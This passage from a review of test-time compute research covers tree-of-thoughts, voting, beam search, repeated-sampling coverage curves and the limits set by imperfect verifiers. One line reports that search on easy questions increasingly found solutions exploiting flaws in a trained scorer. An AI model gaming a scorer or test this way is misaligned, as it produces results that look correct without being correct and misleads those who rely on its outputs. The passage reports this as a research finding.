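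The rerun confirmed the tree's advantage with GPT-4. Wang, Jain and colleagues checked every finished equation and found a correct one for 76% of the puzzles with the tree and 56% with 100 chains. When they used the cheaper GPT-3.5 for the ratings, the tree's cost fell to about $0.34 per puzzle and it still solved 72%. When they instead picked at random which states to keep, it solved only 4%, so the ratings were essential, though a weaker model could supply them.

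When GPT-3.5 both proposed and rated the steps, the tree beat a single chain but not 100 chains. Yao and colleagues reported 19% for the tree and 3% for a single chain. In the rerun, which used a modified rating prompt, the tree found a solution for 35% of the puzzles, but 100 chains found one for 46%. GPT-3.5 was especially weak at proposing steps. In the original experiments, the tree reached 31% when GPT-3.5 proposed steps and GPT-4 rated them, and 64% when the models swapped roles.

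The benefit was also small on ordinary maths problems. For GSM8K, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write five strategies and vote for the best, then write five solutions based on it and vote again. Accuracy on 100 questions rose from 86% with one chain to 90%. A difference of four questions could easily be chance, and they didn't test whether a plain majority vote using the same amount of compute would have done as well.

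Imperfect ratings can also make the search discard correct solutions. On 20 small crosswords, the tree search solved four, while a version that never discarded a state for a bad rating found solutions to three puzzles that the tree search had missed. GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct entry as impossible because it didn't recognise a rare word. The version without discarding still did worse overall because it wasted more of its limited steps.

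### Comparisons at equal budgets

Wang, Jain and colleagues compared several reasoning strategies on 100 questions from each of five maths and general-knowledge datasets. They allowed about 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting over chains of thought beat the more complex methods on most of the datasets and roughly matched them on HotpotQA. Much of the improvement in earlier papers had come from using more computation than the baseline did.

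One of the losing methods was multi-agent debate, in which copies of the model read each other's answers and answer again. The answers became less varied with each round, and the copies could converge on the same mistake. Another was Reflexion, in which the model criticises its attempt and tries again. It beat voting by a wide margin when an oracle checked its answers, but fell behind when GPT-4 did the checking. On GSM8K, GPT-4 accepted 99% of correct answers but recognised only 16% of incorrect ones.

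The best strategy can also depend on the difficulty of the question. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using 500 competition maths problems and a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained a separate scorer to predict, at each step, how likely a solution was to end correctly. One method sampled complete solutions and used the scorer to choose a final answer. The other, beam search, kept the highest-scoring partial solutions after each step, much as tree of thoughts does.

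With small budgets, beam search did better. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions per question, its lead disappeared and it often fell behind. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty for the model, which showed why:

- On the two easiest levels, more search made results worse. It increasingly found solutions that exploited flaws in the scorer, such as ones that ended in repetitive, uninformative steps.
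- On the next two levels, beam search consistently did better than choosing among complete solutions.
- On the hardest level, neither method made much progress.

They found a similar pattern when they trained the model to revise its answers. Easy questions gained most from one long series of revisions, while harder ones did best with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. But about 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so the system still had to choose among the versions.

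Picking the best method for each difficulty level matched or nearly matched standard sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. But the researchers did not count the 2,048 samples they used to estimate each question's difficulty. This is eight times the largest budget they tested, so a user would need to estimate difficulty with much less computation to realise the saving. The researchers suggested that some of the computation could serve both to estimate difficulty and to solve the problem.

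Snell and colleagues also asked when extra inference compute can replace a larger model. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as inference. Suppose the larger model has M times as many weights, and let R be the number of tokens users will generate divided by the number of training tokens. To match the larger model's total for training and use, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by

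M + 3(M − 1)/R.

When the larger model is 14 times the size, this allows the smaller one about 258 times as much inference compute if R is 0.16, but only about 16 times as much if R is 22. The allowance shrinks as R rises because the compute saved on training is spread over more use. In the experiments, the smaller model with extra inference compute generally won on easy and medium questions when R was low. The larger model usually did better on the hardest questions or when R was high.

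A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), found that the best strategy also depends on which model writes the solutions and which scores them. With a suitable combination, a model with 1 billion weights outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500.

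## Repeated sampling and the coverage curve

Majority voting usually stops improving after a few dozen attempts, but coverage can keep rising long after that. In *Large Language Monkeys* (July 2024), Brown and colleagues measured how far coverage rises on five tasks.

| Task | Problems | What decides if an attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 128 | Answer key |
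| MATH, harder competition problems | 128 | Answer key |
| MiniF2F-MATH, theorems in the formal language Lean | 130 | Lean's proof checker |
| CodeContests, programming contests | 140 | The benchmark's test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite, reported faults in real software | 300 | The software project's own tests |

On the first four tasks, two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, made 10,000 independent attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt was a whole session of searching and editing a project's code, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made only 250 to limit the cost. Coverage rose steadily on all five tasks as attempts increased. With one attempt each, GPT-4o did better than these three models, but with enough attempts they all passed its single-attempt score.

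On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best published system, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. However, that system made one attempt per issue, while the 56% counts an issue as solved if any of 250 attempts passes the benchmark's hidden tests. A developer fixing a new bug has no such tests to identify a successful attempt.

The tests are also imperfect. For 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues, the same code sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Brown and colleagues ran those tests 11 times and took the majority result, and found a similar trend when they excluded those issues. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct, so measured coverage there may be too low.

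### Smaller models with more attempts

Brown and colleagues also compared the two Llama models at equal inference compute. The 8-billion-weight model always had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, where its extra attempts more than made up for its lower accuracy. On CodeContests, the 70-billion-weight model was almost always the better choice.

Repeated sampling from the weaker model also solved more issues for less money on SWE-bench Lite. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The DeepSeek result again depends on using the hidden tests to choose among attempts. The saving also disappears with many more attempts, since 250 DeepSeek attempts cost $1.80 per issue, about ten times as much as one attempt with Claude.

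Very small models showed some of the largest increases. Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, went from 0.02% on CodeContests with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, an open research model with 160 million weights, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But none of the eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights, solved a single CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

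### A formula for the curve

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of their results. If c is coverage and k is the number of samples,

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Both are negative. With one sample the formula gives c = exp(a), which is below 100% only if a is negative. Because b is negative, k^b shrinks towards zero as k grows, and coverage approaches 100%.

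For SWE-bench Lite, a curve through the two published endpoints has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It gives 26.9% coverage with five attempts, fairly close to the measured 29.6%.

The formula gives an S-shaped curve when coverage is plotted against the logarithm of k, with a slope of b·c·ln c. The slope is greatest when coverage is about 37%, and it stays within a fifth of that maximum while coverage is between 20% and 60%, so growth looks log-linear in this range. At 95% coverage, the slope has fallen to about an eighth of its maximum. Any log-linear trend in coverage must eventually flatten because coverage can't exceed 100%.

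The curves for models of the same family also had similar shapes and differed mainly in their horizontal position. Related models therefore need to multiply their number of samples by about the same factor to go from one level of coverage to another, even if they start from very different numbers of samples.

The formula doesn't always fit the data. Coverage for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model clearly departed from it on MiniF2F, and Brown and colleagues describe their fits as less exact than the scaling laws for training.

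### Why the average rises slowly

For a single problem with success rate p, coverage should rise quickly because the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why the average over many problems instead follows a power law, falling in proportion to a fixed power of k. They used the Pythia models' attempts at the 128 MATH problems to confirm that the chance of failure falls exponentially on individual problems.

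The average changes slowly because a small share of problems have extremely low success rates. As k grows, the model soon solves the easier problems, so these very hard ones make up a growing share of the unsolved problems. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(−b−1), where b is the negative exponent in the formula for coverage. Under mild assumptions, only this shape near zero produces that law.

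For example, suppose the success rates follow a Beta(0.25, 1) distribution, in which the share of problems with a success rate below x is x^0.25. The average success rate is 20%, but a tenth of the problems have a rate below 0.01%. The table compares this benchmark with one where every problem has a success rate of exactly 20%.

| Samples | Coverage, mixed difficulty | Coverage, equal difficulty |
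|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% |
| 100 | 71% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 84% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 91% | over 99.99% |

At large k, each tenfold increase in samples on the mixed benchmark solves about 44% of the remaining problems, so each increase adds fewer percentage points of coverage than the last.

Real benchmarks look like the mixed case. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fitted Beta distributions to Brown and colleagues' curves and found exponents of around 0.35 at the hard end, not far from the 0.25 in the example. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calculated that the smaller Llama model solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, its coverage with ten samples would be 96%. Its actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

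Some problems may also be impossible for a model to solve. Coverage would then level off below 100%, which the formula doesn't allow. Iyengar found that 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed set, had not been solved by any of the 175 systems submitted to its leaderboard. Nobody has shown that unsolvable problems caused the poor fit on MiniF2F, but they would make any forecast of near-perfect coverage wrong.

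### Forecasting coverage from small samples

A reliable formula would let developers estimate coverage at 10,000 samples without drawing them all. The usual method is to measure coverage at small k, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out several statistical flaws in this method. The points on the line all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also appear only at values of k beyond those measured.

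This last problem can be serious. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k samples is 0.7/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 80% with one sample to 15% with ten, mostly because the first term shrinks. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts that only 0.1% of problems will be unsolved after 10,000 samples. The actual share is 4%, nearly all of it from the second term, which shrinks much more slowly.

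Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary across problems, by fitting a Beta distribution to the number of successes and attempts on each one, and then calculate coverage from that distribution. They also take more samples on the hardest problems, since these determine coverage at large k. Using 10,000 samples in total, they predicted the coverage measured with 10,000 samples per problem much more accurately than earlier methods did.

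A later test by Iyengar was less favourable to the Beta distribution. It used 32 samples for every MATH and CodeContests problem to forecast coverage at up to 8,192 samples. A fitted power law was off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and a Beta distribution by 3.3. Because every problem got the same number of samples, the test doesn't rule out a benefit from sampling hard problems more, but it gives no reason to prefer the Beta distribution on its own.

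### Correct answers that nobody picks out

Brown and colleagues tried three ways to choose one answer to each maths problem: a majority vote, picking the solution that a reward model (a trained scorer) scored highest, and a vote weighted by those scores. With the smaller Llama model on MATH, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% (126 of 128 problems) at 10,000, while the best result from any of the three methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% (53 problems).

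The gap was smaller on GSM8K, where the model was more often right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, reanalysed the same samples and found that voting levelled off at 87% while coverage reached 100%.

The gains from choosing the highest-scoring answer also usually stop growing early. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studied 185 collections of scored answers. In the median case, accuracy with ten samples was within about 3 percentage points of its peak.

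### Were the correct answers guesses?

Some of the coverage on maths problems may come from luck, since the final answer is often a small whole number. If a model produces the right number without solving the problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000.

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) compared repeated sampling with a list of the most common answers in the benchmark's training set. The paper found that this list, which is the same for every question, had higher coverage than some language models. It also reports that on MATH and a set of factual questions, informed lists of answers matched or beat repeated sampling with far fewer attempts.

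Brown and colleagues had checked for this by reading 105 chains of thought that led the smaller Llama model to the listed answer on GSM8K. They judged 96 to be sound and six to be faulty. The other three were for a problem whose answer key wrongly gives an average loss of $3 instead of $3.50. The smaller model received credit for answering $3, while the larger model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts.

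These readings are good evidence that the model really solved most of the GSM8K problems, but they cover one model on one fairly easy benchmark. Only 15 of the chains came from problems that it solved less than 10% of the time, where lucky guesses matter most. We can infer little from the readings about Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH. Guessing could explain why that model did so well there while every Pythia model failed on CodeContests, since a working program is much harder to hit by chance than a short number. Pythia's lack of training on code could also explain the failure. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that a correct answer can follow from flawed reasoning, which is a problem for any benchmark that checks only final answers.

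### Choosing among programs without the hidden tests

Several members of the same group later built a system that had to choose its own answer. Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make ten attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. In each attempt, the model wrote both a fix and a test for it, ran them, and revised them over several rounds. The system then selected a fix in three steps:

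1. It ran all ten tests on all ten fixes.
2. It kept the three fixes that passed the most tests.
3. The model wrote further tests to tell those three apart, and chose one.

Coverage was 69.8%, and choosing a fix at random would have solved 45.8% of the issues. The system solved 57.4%, about half of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. The run cost about $2,300, and the final selection accounted for 6% of that.

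Selection was harder when the candidates came from different systems. Ehrlich and colleagues combined their final fixes with those of the four leading systems on the benchmark. Coverage rose to 80.8%, but the selected fixes solved 66.2% of the problems, compared with 60.9% for a random choice and 62.8% for the best single system. Selection achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over random choice.

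These results support a more modest claim than the 56% on SWE-bench Lite suggests. Extra attempts improve real software repair when the system must judge its own work, but much of the increase in coverage is lost because the system fails to select a correct attempt.

### How faulty tests limit the gain

Even unlimited sampling can't make up for a test that accepts wrong programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a system that samples until a program passes. They chose programs using the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, then used much larger sets of tests to check whether those programs were correct.

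Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests despite being wrong. One faulty program converted decimal numbers to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For several weaker models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt from GPT-4o. More sampling can't close that gap because it produces more passing programs without making them more reliable.

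Stroebl and colleagues also estimated how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They gave each correct program a value of 1, no result a value of 0, and each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of up to 8. With a penalty of 4, a program is worth returning only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. At that penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computation was free. Models tend to solve easy problems within a few attempts, so a program that first passes after many attempts usually belongs to a hard problem and is more likely to be wrong. The best limit was higher for some models when the penalty was smaller.

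Iyengar gives a formula for this limit. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability tp, and the verifier accepts it, right or wrong, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system returns one accepted answer at random, its chance of success with N attempts is

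(tp/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first part is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. If the model is right 5% of the time and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, success can't exceed about 51%, although coverage approaches 100%. If the model is right half the time, the limit with the same verifier is about 95%. Verifier errors therefore reduce success most on hard problems, where repeated sampling could help most.

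Wrong programs from stronger models can be more likely to pass a fixed set of tests. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong HumanEval programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weaker model is right 10% of the time and only 5% of its wrong programs pass, about 31% of its passing programs are wrong.

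Using several language models as judges doesn't reliably solve the problem, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them had been accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing a single judge call with the majority verdict of nine changed the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. On the GPQA science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the same change added 4.8 points with 64 samples.
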